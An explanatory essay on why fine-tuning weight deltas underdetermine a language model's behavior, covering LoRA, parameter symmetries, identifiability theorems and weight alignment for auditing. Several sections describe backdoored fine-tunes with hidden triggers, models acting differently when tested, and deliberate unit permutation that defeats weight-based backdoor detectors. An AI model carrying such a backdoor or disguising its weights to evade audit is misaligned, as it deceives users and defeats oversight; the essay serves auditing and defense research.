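# Why weight deltas underdetermine behavior: symmetries, spread-out effects and hidden changes

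## Weights, deltas and behavior

A neural network computes its output through many steps of simple arithmetic, using numbers called weights that are learned from examples during training. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually for a much shorter time, to adjust its weights for a new purpose, such as following instructions or answering in Turkish. Anyone who has both versions can subtract the old weights from the new to get the weight delta, which records exactly how much each weight changed. Working out from the delta how the model's behavior changed is often much harder.

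Most weights are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A matrix turns one vector (a list of numbers) into another, whose entries are weighted sums of the first vector's entries. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) turns (3, 1) into (5, 1). A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, assigns each token a vector, and passes the vectors through many layers of matrices. Between the matrices, it applies simple nonlinear steps. A common one, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The model then outputs a probability for each possible next token. The model's architecture specifies how many matrices there are, what shapes they have, and what happens between them.

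### What fine-tuning changes

The base model is the trusted model before fine-tuning, and the suspect model is the fine-tuned model under audit. For a single matrix, the delta is ΔW = W_suspect − W_base; for all the parameters together, the usual symbol is Δθ. Suppose fine-tuning changes the top row of the little matrix above from (1, 2) to (1, 3). Then ΔW has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the output for the input (3, 1) changes from (5, 1) to (6, 1). The difference, (1, 0), is ΔW times the input.

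*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) starts from the identity W_suspect·a − W_base·a = ΔW·a, where a is the input vector to the matrix. It holds exactly, but only if the matrix receives the same a in both models, which is generally not the case after the first changed layer. If the suspect's earlier layers produce a′ instead of a, the output of the matrix changes by ΔW·a′ + W_base·(a′ − a). The second term is the effect of the old weights on the changed input, and inspecting this layer's ΔW can't reveal it. Such terms accumulate over dozens of layers, with nonlinear steps in between.

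In full fine-tuning every weight can change, so the delta has as many entries as the model has weights, which is 175 billion for GPT-3. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) proposed a much smaller kind of update. The method freezes W_base and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the delta, so an input x gives W_base·x + BAx. A constant factor, omitted here, scales the product. B starts at zero, so training begins from the base model's exact behavior. The product has low rank, so it responds to only a few independent directions of its input. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, a full delta has about 151 million entries, while a rank-4 pair B and A has 98,304. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the file stored for each fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. This file, called an adapter, can only be run with the base model loaded.

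The effect of a weight change also depends on where in the network it is. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each token has a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Reader matrices take the residual stream as input. They include the query, key and value matrices of attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Writer matrices produce the vectors that a layer adds back. The usual design has two per layer: the attention output matrix and the down-projection of the feed-forward block (the MLP). Fine-tuning a model to detect the word "ledger" will typically alter reader matrices, while fine-tuning it to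 print "HACKED" will typically alter writer matrices.

Two common tools for describing a delta are the Frobenius norm and the singular value decomposition (SVD). The Frobenius norm measures the delta's size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), it is 5. The SVD describes the delta's directions by splitting it into a sum of rank-one parts, ordered by strength. Each part takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by the part's strength, called the singular value, and outputs the result along an output direction. The same matrix splits into a part of strength 4, which maps the second input coordinate to the second output coordinate, and a part of strength 3, which does the same for the first.

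### Behavior, and why auditors would rather read than run

Behavior here means a model's outputs over a stated range of inputs. An example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows why the range must be stated. Khilar trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Khilar also planted a backdoor in some of them, which is a hidden behavior switched on by a particular input feature, the trigger. If the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", these models agreed with whatever the user had suggested. A working backdoor of this kind flips nearly every triggered answer but leaves accuracy on ordinary questions at about 88%, the same as before. The honest and backdoored models therefore behave alike on ordinary questions but not on triggered ones, so a claim that behavior did not change has a definite meaning only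 if it specifies the inputs.

Weight-only analysis examines the suspect model's weights without running that model. It may run the base model, which the auditor already trusts, and Khilar's method does so once. Zhong and Raghunathan's method is only partly weight-only. It extracts directions from the delta without running anything, but then watches for those directions while the suspect processes live prompts. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, set the task of answering plain-language questions about what a fine-tune changed. Their method isn't weight-only, because it attaches an extra adapter to the suspect and runs it to get the answers.

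The main reason to want weight-only methods is that an auditor who tests a backdoored model has to find the phrase that triggers the backdoor. Khilar's trigger is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows nearly six billion billion four-token strings. Sample data rarely helps, because developers often release weights without the training data, and ordinary data lacks the inputs a backdoor is designed to respond to. Auditors also have many models to check. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of a single model, Llama-2 7B, on the sharing site Hugging Face in July 2025. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, argue that running each of thousands of adapters on test prompts is too slow for a site of that size. They add that some models behave differently when they appear to be under test,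 and a calculation on stored weights avoids this problem because it doesn't run the model. The calculation can also take little compute. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a size statistic that takes under a second of ordinary processor time per adapter.

Khilar also argues that testing a model means running software nobody trusts. This seems the weaker argument for a bare language model, because it outputs only a list of probabilities, which an auditor can keep in a sandbox. The argument is stronger when the model can call tools or act on other systems. Running a suspect model can also expose a backdoor, and the best such method Khilar cites detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

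### What the weights settle, and what gets lost

A model's architecture and full set of weights together determine its output probabilities for any input. Two runs on the same input can still differ in wording, because the software around the model may draw each token at random from those probabilities. Behavior is underdetermined when the available evidence is compatible with several different behaviors. The full weights therefore don't underdetermine behavior, but in practice the available evidence is usually less than the full weights, or more than anyone can work through.

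A delta alone does not determine what function a model computes, because its effect depends on the base model's weights. For example, a single ReLU unit might multiply its input by a weight w and replace negative results with zero. Suppose a delta adds 2 to w. If w was 1, it becomes 3, and the output triples for every positive input. If w was −5, it becomes −3, and the output for those inputs stays at zero.

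In real models, a delta's effect depends on whether the model it is added to is arranged like the one it came from. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, took five checkpoints saved during the original training of one model, OLMo 2 7B, and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics data. Fine-tuning the earliest checkpoint raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 13.2% to 45.1%. Adding the resulting delta to the last checkpoint cut that checkpoint's score from 65.5% to 19.6%. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, moved deltas between two separately trained image models, and accuracy fell on all four tasks, by 22 points on one of them. When they first reordered each delta to match the new model's internal units, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 5 points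 instead.

Some pairs of base models are similar enough for a delta from one to work on the other. Lin and colleagues added the instruction-tuning delta of Llama 3.0 to the base version of Llama 3.1. The resulting model scored 83.3% on an instruction-following test, compared with 36.4% for the base alone and slightly less than 83.3% for the official instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. But an auditor can't tell whether two bases are similar enough without knowing what they are, and a developer may name the wrong base or none, or merge an adapter into the base weights and publish only the sum. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* lists merged adapters among the cases where the delta may no longer be recoverable.

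Summaries lose information in a different way, by reducing a delta's millions of numbers to a few. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe each adapter by 20 numbers, five for each of four attention matrices in one layer: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy of the singular values (how evenly strength spreads over the directions), and a measure of how heavy-tailed the entries are. Flipping the sign of every entry in those deltas leaves all 20 numbers unchanged but reverses the adapter's effect on each matrix's output. Rinaldi and colleagues note, from earlier work, that subtracting a delta instead of adding it can suppress the behavior that the fine-tune taught. The summary may still work as an alarm, which only has to separate unusual adapters from ordinary ones, but an auditor cannot learn from it what the adapter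 does. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* makes the same distinction. Its weight statistic shows that something is anomalous, but finding out what the model responds to requires tests that run it.

An auditor who has all the weights of both the base and the suspect model may still lack the compute to answer some questions about their behavior. Testing one input takes one run of the model, but questions about all inputs, or about whether a certain kind of input exists, can take far more. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies several such questions for networks built from ReLU units. Deciding whether two networks compute the same function is co-NP-complete. An input on which they disagree is easy to check, but no known method always finds one quickly. Deciding whether a network has a trigger is harder still, one level up in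 the standard ranking of such problems. A trigger here is a setting of a few chosen input values, drawn from a finite list, that forces a given output whatever the rest of the input is, so even confirming a proposed trigger means checking every input that could contain it.

The problem is also hard in theory for transformers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any input makes a transformer encoder give a stated output. This question is undecidable with idealized arithmetic, so no program can answer it in every case. It becomes decidable with the fixed-width numbers that real computers use, but in some settings the worst cases take exponential time or more, as far as anyone knows. These are all worst-case results. Wurm points out that a problem this hard in general may still have easy instances, and an auditor would accept a trigger that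 succeeds on most of a few hundred test prompts.

Goel and colleagues illustrate the same gap with a short program that computes a cryptographic hash of its input and prints "yes" if the hash equals a stored value, and "no" otherwise. Anyone who reads the code can see both possible outputs, but finding an input that produces "yes" is computationally infeasible. They offer this as a possible explanation, which they call partly speculative, for one of their own results. Their method could name the hidden topic of a backdoored model, but when they retrained it to name the trigger, it got 0 of 100 right on each of five models. The triggers were three-digit codes, so guessing would have scored about the same. The analogy is also imperfect, because a three-digit code can be found by trying all thousand possibilities. The program does show that someone can have full access to a mechanism without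 knowing what triggers it.

### Two ways to be misled

Similar-looking summaries of weight deltas can come from models that behave differently. Khilar scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly a delta acts on it, and compared the rankings from two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of one base model. The rankings correlated at +0.78, because much of what the score picks up belongs to the base model and would appear after almost any fine-tune. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One of their weight-only readouts ranked the trigger at or near the top for several backdoored models, but ranked it just as high for the controls. The readout therefore showed that the fine-tune had learned to read the phrase, but not whether the phrase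 changed the model's behavior. A fuller description of the delta, controls, or a test of the candidate phrase on the model can correct this kind of error.

Very different weights can also produce the same behavior, and examining the delta in more detail does not solve this problem. Reordering a network's hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged. Subtracting the base from the reordered copy still gives a large delta that touches most entries of the matrices involved. An auditor therefore needs a way of comparing models that ignores such reordering. An attacker can also reorder units deliberately to hide a change. When Petrowitsch and colleagues permuted the hidden units of backdoored models, the weight-based methods they tested no longer detected the backdoor, while methods that ran the models still did.

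## Changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged

A parameter symmetry is a transformation of the weights that leaves the model's output unchanged on every input. Reordering hidden units is the best-known case. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the symmetries of common network components. In most of these symmetries, a change to one matrix passes through whatever comes next, and an opposite change to the following matrix cancels it.

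### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

Consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W2 σ(W1x), where σ applies the same nonlinear function to every entry of a vector. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Its transpose Pᵀ restores the original order, so PᵀP is the identity. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, replace W1 with PW1 and W2 with W2Pᵀ, and show in one line that the function stays the same:

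W2Pᵀ σ(PW1x) = W2PᵀP σ(W1x) = W2 σ(W1x).

The first step holds because reordering the entries and then applying σ gives the same result as applying σ and then reordering. This is true of any function applied to each entry separately, so the symmetry isn't specific to ReLU. If the units have biases, the biases are reordered along with the units. A layer with n units has n! possible orders. Each feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units, so it has 3,072! equivalent orderings, a number with more than 9,000 digits.

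A network with one input, two ReLU units and no biases is small enough to check by hand. Give the units incoming weights (2, −1) and outgoing weights (1, 3), so that

f(x) = 1·ReLU(2x) + 3·ReLU(−x).

For positive x only the first unit is active, and the output is 2x. For negative x only the second is active, and the output is 3|x|. The four weights together have norm √15, or about 3.87. Swapping the units gives incoming weights (−1, 2) and outgoing weights (3, 1). The delta is (−3, 3) for the incoming weights and (2, −2) for the outgoing ones, and its norm is √26, or about 5.10. This is larger than the norm of the original weights, yet the output is the same for every x. Changing only the outgoing weight 3 to 2 in the original network gives a delta of norm 1, but it changes the output for every negative input from 3|x| to 2|x|.

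ReLU units also allow rescaling. For any positive λ, ReLU(λz) = λ ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ leaves the output unchanged. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) defines this operation separately for each hidden unit, so a layer with n units has n independent scales. With λ = 100, the first unit of the example gets an incoming weight of 200 and an outgoing weight of 0.01. The delta's norm is about 198, and the output is still 2x for positive x. Since λ can be arbitrarily large, so can a delta that leaves the output unchanged. A negative λ doesn't work, because it would switch the unit on where it used to be off.

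Lim and colleagues give the general rule that any linear transformation that passes through the nonlinearity produces a symmetry. For example, tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of all of a tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but arbitrary rescaling does not.

Llama-style language models use a feed-forward block called SwiGLU, which has three matrices:

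W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)].

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden unit therefore multiplies a gate value by an up value, and the down matrix writes the result to the residual stream. Kim (2026) notes in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that multiplying a unit's row of W_up by c and dividing its column of W_down by c leaves the layer's output unchanged. This works for any nonzero c, including negative ones, because no nonlinearity acts on the up value. The gate row can't be rescaled in the same way, because SiLU(cz) generally doesn't equal c·SiLU(z). Reordering the hidden units still leaves the output unchanged if the rows of W_gate and W_up and the columns of W_down are all reordered in the same way.

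### Basis changes in attention

An attention head computes a query W_Q x for the current token and a key W_K y for each token it can attend to. The score for a token is the dot product xᵀW_QᵀW_K y. Softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1. The head uses these to average the value vectors W_V y, and the matrix W_O maps the average back to the residual stream. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads leaves its function unchanged if all four matrices of each head move together.

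Within a head, queries and keys matter only through their dot products. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, shows what this allows. Let D be the width of the head and S any invertible D × D matrix. Replace W_Q with SW_Q and W_K with S⁻ᵀW_K, where S⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Sᵀ. The score becomes

xᵀW_QᵀSᵀS⁻ᵀW_K y = xᵀW_QᵀW_K y.

An invertible matrix S can rotate, stretch or mix the head's internal coordinates. The value and output matrices can be changed in the same way as the query and key matrices. Replacing W_V with SW_V and W_O with W_O S⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged, because a weighted average of transformed vectors equals the transformed average, and S⁻¹ then undoes the transformation. S can differ between queries and values, and between heads.

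Morrow counts D² free directions for each query-key pair and as many for each value-output pair, where D is the head width. In a standard layer with H heads, the total number of free directions is 1/(2H) of the number of attention weights. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads of width 64 per layer, so each pair has 4,096 free directions, and the total is 1/24 of the number of attention weights, or about 4%. Moving along these directions can still change every entry of the query, key, value and output matrices.

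The products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V stay the same under these basis changes. Quantities like these, which are computed from the weights and unchanged by a given symmetry, are called invariants. The Frobenius norm of W_Q alone is not invariant under general basis changes, because S can scale it up or down.

Softmax adds a symmetry of its own, since it ignores any amount added equally to all its inputs. Suppose someone adds a vector t to the key bias of a standard head. Every score for a given query q then rises by the same q·t, and the attention weights stay where they were. The same holds at the end of a language model, where the last matrix computes a score for each possible next token. As Zhao and colleagues point out for softmax layers in general, adding one vector to every row of this matrix raises all the scores equally. The delta can touch every entry of the matrix without moving a single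 probability. (In models that reuse this matrix to embed the input tokens, the change would have other effects.)

### Rotary embeddings and shared keys

Attention alone does not account for word order, so a model needs some encoding of position. The original transformer adds a vector of sines and cosines to each token's vector. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding this vector preserves the symmetries of an attention layer, because it only shifts the layer's input.

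Many recent models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) instead, which act between the query and the key. RoPE splits a head's D coordinates into D/2 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. The score between a query q and a key k becomes qᵀRk, where the rotation R depends only on the distance between the two tokens. After a basis change the score is

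qᵀSᵀ R S⁻ᵀk.

With RoPE, the rotation R sits between Sᵀ and S⁻ᵀ, so they cancel only if SᵀR = RSᵀ for every distance between tokens. S can't mix coordinates from different pairs, because the pairs rotate at different speeds. Within a pair, S must commute with rotations, so its 2 × 2 block has rows (a, −b) and (b, a) and can only rotate and scale the pair. Each pair therefore has two free numbers, and a head of width D has D, compared with D² without RoPE. For a head of width 64, that is 64 free numbers instead of 4,096.

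The symmetries that remain under RoPE still matter to an auditor who looks at weight sizes. Multiplying all of a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c is still an exact symmetry, as Kim notes, so either matrix can have any norm. RoPE doesn't affect the value-output pair, which keeps all its D² symmetry directions. RoPE breaks the key-bias symmetry, because the rotation makes the effect of t depend on each token's position.

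Grouped-query attention also reduces the freedom, because several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory. Multiplying the shared key matrix by S⁻ᵀ requires multiplying the query matrix of every head in the group by the same S. Changing the shared value matrix likewise requires the same correction to every output matrix in the group. A layer with 32 query heads in eight groups therefore has eight independent query-key basis changes instead of 32. Query heads can swap places within a group, and whole groups can swap places, but a head can't move to a group with different keys and values.

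### The residual stream and LoRA adapters

Some symmetries involve the whole model. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, describe a program that traces a model's code and works out which matrix axes must be permuted together. Permuting a hidden layer involves the two neighboring matrices, while permuting the residual stream involves every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, since they must all use the same coordinate order.

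In many recent models, the residual stream can be rotated arbitrarily, as well as permuted, without changing the function. These models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries before a layer reads it. A rotation U leaves the root mean square unchanged. To rotate the stream, one multiplies the token embeddings and writer matrices by U from the left, and the reader matrices by Uᵀ from the right. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which has to be merged into the reader matrices first. Tran and colleagues, who credit the observation to Theus and colleagues (2025), add that the older LayerNorm needs further rewriting before the rotation works. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which a rotation can change. A single rotation changes nearly every large matrix in the model, so the delta would look like thorough retraining.

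LoRA adapters have a symmetry that is easier to handle because it changes only the two factors in the adapter file, B and A, and not their product, the weight delta. For any invertible r × r matrix G, where r is the adapter's rank, replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves the product unchanged, since BGG⁻¹A = BA. For example, if B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 0), their product has rows (3, 0) and (6, 0). Multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 gives the same product. An auditor who compares the norms of A across adapters can be misled by this symmetry, but can avoid the problem by multiplying B by A first.

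### Where such changes come from

Ordinary fine-tuning probably produces few large changes of this kind. A short run that starts from the base model is unlikely to reorder thousands of hidden units by accident. Continuous symmetries, such as rescalings and basis changes, leave the training loss constant, so its gradient has no component along them. But common optimizers don't follow the gradient exactly. Morrow points out that methods with momentum or higher-order terms can drift along these directions, and finds some drift in small training runs. Part of the delta from ordinary fine-tuning may therefore have no effect on the function.

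Developers also rewrite models on purpose for harmless reasons, and Kim lists several examples from model compression. Before storing weights at lower precision, some methods even out the ranges of adjacent layers, and others move scale from a layer's activations into its weights. One pruning method rotates the model's internal representation before deleting rows and columns. These preparatory steps preserve the function. If a developer applies one of them to a fine-tuned model and publishes the result, subtracting the base model's weights gives a large delta even if fine-tuning did very little.

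Any score that depends on the choice of coordinates for the weights can change while the function stays fixed. In the main experiment, Kim rescaled the query and key matrices of a text classifier in opposite directions, checked that its predictions were identical, and then pruned 22 attention heads from each version according to the size of their gradients. The two lists of pruned heads differed in four heads. One pruned model scored 94.84% on the validation set and the other 50.92%, which is about chance on this two-way task. Computing the gradients required running the model, so the problem also affects methods that use more than the weights.

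### When a ReLU network has other symmetries

If the symmetries above were the only ones, an auditor could decide whether two networks compute the same function by checking whether one is a reordered and rescaled copy of the other. For ReLU networks, this would be easy to check by scaling each unit's incoming weights and bias to a standard length and matching the units layer by layer. Researchers call a network's parameters identifiable if any other weights for the same architecture that compute the same function differ from them only by the known symmetries.

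Zhao and colleagues report that, according to theorems from the early 1990s, the weights of a tanh network can be identified from its function under known conditions, up to reordering and sign flips. Identifying the weights of a ReLU network is harder because a ReLU unit outputs exactly zero for half of its possible inputs, so some of its weights may have no effect.

The simplest exceptions involve dead units. Stock and Gribonval observe that if all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights and bias can take any values. A unit can also be dead because it never switches on. For example, a unit in the second hidden layer always outputs zero if its incoming weights and bias are all negative, because its inputs come from other ReLU units and are never negative. Small changes to its incoming weights keep it off, and changes of any size to its outgoing weights have no effect.

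If two units are duplicates, with the same incoming weights and bias, their outgoing weights v1 and v2 affect the output only through their sum. A delta could add 50 to v1 and subtract 50 from v2 without changing the output.

There are also exceptions without dead or duplicate units. The following two networks are equal for all x1 and x2:

ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x1 − x2)

ReLU(−x1) + ReLU(−x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2)

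The second network flips the sign of every incoming weight in the first. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the difference between the two networks is x1 + x2 − (x1 + x2) = 0. No reordering or positive rescaling turns one into the other. But they compute the same function only because of an exact cancellation among the weights, which almost any small change to the weights destroys. For networks with one hidden layer, Stock and Gribonval prove identifiability if the network has no "twins" (units that switch on or off at the same boundary) and is "irreducible", which rules out cancellations like the one above, where the three units have different boundaries.

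### What the ReLU theorems establish

Results for deeper networks came later. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) review two earlier ones in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*. Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved a uniqueness result, excluding some degenerate weights, for networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. Grigsby and colleagues (2023) covered networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar prove that every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width two or more has an open set of identifiable parameters. "Open" means that any sufficiently small change to the weights of a network in the set gives another network in the set, so the set has positive volume.

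The proof relies on creases in the function. Each ReLU unit switches on or off at a boundary in input space, and the function generally has a crease there. Units in the first layer produce straight creases. The crease of a later unit bends where it crosses that of an earlier one, because the earlier unit's switching changes the later unit's input. The bends therefore show which unit comes first, and the position and sharpness of the creases determine the weights up to reordering and rescaling. Rolnick and Kording (2020) had used this idea to reconstruct a network from its outputs. Their method requires visible crossings between the creases of units in adjacent layers. Grillo and Montúfar construct networks that have all these crossings and show that the crossings survive small changes to the weights. They then exclude the functions that some degenerate set of weights could also produce.

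Each hidden unit has one scale that can change without changing the function, so the number of independent ways the function can vary is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters including biases, so its functions form a ten-dimensional family.

The word "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures. The theorem doesn't imply that most trained networks are identifiable, and Grillo and Montúfar list the volume of the identifiable set as an open question. Experiments by Grigsby and colleagues, which Zhao and colleagues summarize, suggest that hidden symmetries become rarer as the input and the layers get wider, and more common as networks get deeper. The case of architectures with a hidden layer of width one is also open, and Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some of them have no identifiable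 parameters.

They also prove that removing every unnecessary unit wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose two units in the last hidden layer have only positive incoming weights and biases. Their inputs are never negative, so both units are always on and ReLU has no effect on them. Call their outputs h1 and h2, and their outgoing weights v1 and v2. Change the first unit's incoming weights so that it outputs h1 + 0.1h2, and change the second unit's outgoing weights to v2 − 0.1v1. The total is

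v1(h1 + 0.1h2) + (v2 − 0.1v1)h2 = v1h1 + v2h2,

the same as before. The two units behave like a small linear network, which allows the same basis changes as a value-output pair. For networks with at least two hidden layers, all widths at least two and a last hidden layer of at least four units, Grillo and Montúfar find an open set of parameters with this freedom for which no network with narrower layers computes the same function. One architecture can thus have a region where the function fixes the weights up to reordering and rescaling, and another region where it doesn't. To know which applies, an auditor has to look at the weights of the particular network.

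### What is known for attention

Exceptions are much rarer for attention. An earlier theorem by Tran and colleagues covers standard multi-head attention layers in which every query, key, value and output matrix has full rank D and no two heads have the same query-key product. If two such layers compute the same function, they have the same number of heads and differ only by a reordering of heads and the basis changes described above.

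Their 2026 paper proves the corresponding result for RoPE, with the smaller group of query-key changes. The matrices must again have full rank. Each head's score matrix, W_QᵀRW_K, must be nonzero at every distance, and no two heads may have the same score matrices at all distances. Tran and colleagues take two layers that compute the same function and subtract one from the other, which gives a larger attention layer that outputs zero on every input. They show that heads with different score matrices can't cancel each other, so for every head in one layer, the other layer must have a head with the same score matrices.

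Weights drawn at random satisfy these conditions with probability one, but particular models can violate them. If two heads have identical scores, only the sum of their value-output products matters, much as with duplicate ReLU units. If a developer has pruned a head by setting its output matrix to zero, its query and key weights can take any values without changing the function. An auditor can check for both cases by computing the ranks and comparing the products.

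These theorems describe a single attention layer that could receive any sequence of vectors as input. In a complete language model, a layer receives only the vectors that earlier layers produce from actual text, so some weight changes may leave the model's outputs unchanged even though they change the layer's function on other inputs. Zhao and colleagues describe the related idea of a data-dependent symmetry, which preserves outputs on a given set of inputs but not necessarily on others.

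An auditor who finds a known symmetry that turns the base model's weights into the suspect model's has proved that the two models compute the same function, up to rounding. Even an exhaustive search of the known symmetries can't prove that they differ, because there may be others. Tran and colleagues know of no complete description of the symmetries across all the layers of a deep model.

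## Comparing models after removing the symmetries

An ordinary fine-tune usually keeps the base model's units in their places, so an auditor can subtract one model from the other without first undoing any symmetry. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this shared order to explain why averaging the weights of several fine-tunes of one base often gives a working model. Averaging two separately trained networks usually gives a very bad model, because each training run puts its units in an arbitrary order and the average mixes unrelated features.

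Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) checked this more directly in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on several datasets and averaged pairs of the resulting models, with and without first rotating one model's attention heads to match the other's. The averaged models scored 35.87 out of 100 on one kind of task and 60.88 on another, with or without rotation. If fine-tuning had rotated the heads' internal coordinates, undoing the rotation should have changed these scores. With a larger model, DeBERTa, rotation raised the score on one kind of task from 27.54 to 31.31, so a shared base model does not guarantee perfect alignment. On the other, the score was 2.99 with or without rotation, so averaging must have failed there for some other reason.

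Tests of whether two models share an origin, such as those in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), also use the order of units.

### Files rotated for quantization

Plain subtraction can fail if someone has rotated a fine-tune's weights to prepare them for quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits, for example four instead of 16. A simple quantizer divides the range of values into equal steps, so a single outlier stretches the range and makes the steps too coarse for the other values. A rotation can spread the outlier out, for example by turning (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length but half the range.

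*Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) describes several methods that do this. QuaRot uses random rotations, SpinQuant learns them after training, and Bento and Seabra's own method learns them during training. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 0.5B with and without the learned rotations and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a sample of 2,048 tokens, both versions had a perplexity of 9.56 at full precision. When the weights were rounded to four bits, perplexity rose to 27.69 without the rotations and 16.76 with them.

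Such a rotation changes the weights much more than fine-tuning does, so it hides the effect of fine-tuning from an auditor. If U is a random rotation of a high-dimensional space, UW is nearly at right angles to W, so the norm of the delta UW − W is about √2 times the norm of W. Undoing the rotation removes this part of the delta but leaves rounding error in most of the entries.

The rotation may not be visible in the model's code. Bento and Seabra merge the rotation between the value and output matrices entirely into the stored weights. But a rotation of the feed-forward block's hidden units can't pass through the nonlinearity, so only half of it merges into the down matrix. The other half stays in the code as an extra multiplication, which an auditor can see.

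### Alignment

To align the two models, the auditor searches for the transformation that brings the suspect's weights closest to the base's without changing the suspect's function. The auditor then subtracts the base's weights from those of the aligned copy. For hidden units, Rinaldi and colleagues start from Git Re-Basin, a method that pairs units with similar weights.

The two-unit network from the previous section shows the calculation. Its units have incoming and outgoing weights (2, 1) and (−1, 3), and the swapped copy lists them in the opposite order. The original's first unit has a dot product of 1 with the copy's first unit and 5 with its second. The original's second unit has dot products of 10 and 1. Pairing the units as listed gives a total of 2, and crossing them gives 15, so the method swaps the copy's units. The squared distance between the networks is the sum of their squared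 norms minus twice the total, so the swap reduces it from 15 + 15 − 4 = 26 to 15 + 15 − 30 = 0.

For a single layer with thousands of units, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every order. With several layers, the best order for one depends on the order chosen for its neighbors, and the joint problem is NP-hard, so no known method always solves it quickly. Git Re-Basin therefore reorders one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until reordering any single layer no longer improves the match, so it may miss the best overall match.

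Rotations are easier to align because the best single rotation can be computed exactly. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) aligns the residual stream by first collecting the weights that read from or write to it into one matrix per model, R_A and R_B. It then finds the orthogonal matrix O (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that minimizes ‖R_A − R_B O‖. If the SVD of R_BᵀR_A is UΣVᵀ, the solution is O = UVᵀ. Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of formula inside each attention head and match two language models in less than two seconds.

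Aligning attention heads takes two steps. The first is to pair whole heads using a measure that doesn't depend on each head's internal coordinates, and the second is to align the coordinates within each pair. Rinaldi and colleagues point out that a method that treats all the heads of a layer as one large matrix can move rows from one head to another, which changes the function the model computes. To pair the heads, they compare the singular values of the heads' matrices, while Tran and colleagues compare the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V.

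*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) applies the same idea to models whose layers contain many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts. It first pairs the experts using Gram matrices, such as WᵀW. Reordering an expert's units with a permutation P doesn't change this matrix, because (PW)ᵀPW = WᵀW. The paper then matches the units within each pair.

### Testing alignment by interpolation

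Researchers usually test alignment on independently trained models, by mixing their weights in varying proportions. Let L(θ) be the loss, or average error, of a model with weights θ. The loss barrier between models A and B is the largest value, for t between 0 and 1, of

L(tθ_A + (1 − t)θ_B) − tL(θ_A) − (1 − t)L(θ_B).

If the barrier is about zero, every mixture works roughly as well as the two originals, and the models have linear mode connectivity.

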